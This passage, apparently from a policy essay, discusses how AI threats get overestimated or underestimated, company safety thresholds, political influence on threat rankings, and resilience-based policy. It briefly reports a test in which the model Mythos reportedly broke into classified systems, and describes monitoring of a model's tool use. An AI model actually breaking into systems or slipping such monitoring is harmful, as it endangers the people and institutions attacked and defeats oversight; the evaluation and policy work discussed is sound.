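Officials, contractors and researchers can all gain from an alarming threat, so critics suspect threat inflation. One precedent is the "missile gap" that American politicians warned of in the late 1950s, when some air force estimates put the number of Soviet long-range missiles in the hundreds. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. More recently, the claim that Mythos broke into "almost all" classified systems within hours was more dramatic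 than other people's descriptions of the test.

Governments can also underestimate threats. Montgomery and Yang argue that the 2026 threat assessment still underestimates America's adversaries. The specialists who thought AI was years away from matching a team of virologists underestimated it too, and the British testers' first estimates of how fast its hacking skills were improving were too low. The best protection against both overestimates and underestimates is to publish the evidence and check old forecasts against what happened, though secrecy often prevents this.

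AI companies have mixed motives. Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, it also claimed that Astra was the most capable model it had broadly deployed. But a company may also set its thresholds so high, or define its dangers so narrowly, that they rarely interfere with a product.

Competition can weaken the response to a threat even if the threshold stays the same. Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own commitments from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but the change also means that a developer can guard less against a danger because a rival ignores it.

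These choices may also affect legislation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and European Union laws on frontier AI. If a company leaves out a danger because it is hard to measure, legislators may leave it out too.

In the companies' defence, they know their models best, and the thresholds place burdens on them. OpenAI, for example, uses a lot of computing power to monitor every use of tools by Astra's customers. Outside testers can also check some of the companies' claims, and the British institute's December results support the Critical rating.

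Politics also affects how threats are ranked. The Trump administration has taken misinformation out of AI guidance, and its public threat assessment no longer includes foreign election interference. Its supporters can fairly argue that voters elect a president to set the government's priorities, but that does not justify leaving evidence out of an assessment, because Congress and the public need the evidence to judge those priorities.

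### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone can rank rare AI disasters well enough to base policy on the numbers. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past journeys, or of an eclipse from the laws of physics. They have neither a similar record nor such a theory for an AI catastrophe, so an estimate of 1% or 10% is mostly a feeling expressed as a number.

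*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage whichever forecast turns out to be right. Examples are stronger cyber defences, better protection against pandemics, and institutions that can keep working after an attack. The paper is sceptical of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, because doing so concentrates power and can fail completely if one model leaks. It adds that a model often lacks the information to determine what its work is for. The same email may be marketing or phishing, so an email filter with access to the sender and the link may be better placed to stop phishing.

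Some resilience measures can be worth paying for whichever probability in the worked example is right. Suppose that better DNA screening and disease monitoring would cost $300 million a year and halve the annual chance of the $10 trillion pandemic. They would save an average of $5 billion a year if that chance is 0.1%, and $500 million if it is 0.01%. Both savings exceed the cost, even though the pandemic and the cyberattack swap places in the ranking between the two estimates.

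Critics reply that a government which cannot fund every defence at once needs at least a rough ranking to decide which to build first. Vaccine factories and spare electrical transformers also take years to build, while AI models improve within months. Restricting a model for half a year, much as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience also cannot make every harm tolerable. A country can restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, but a large nuclear war would leave it little to recover with.
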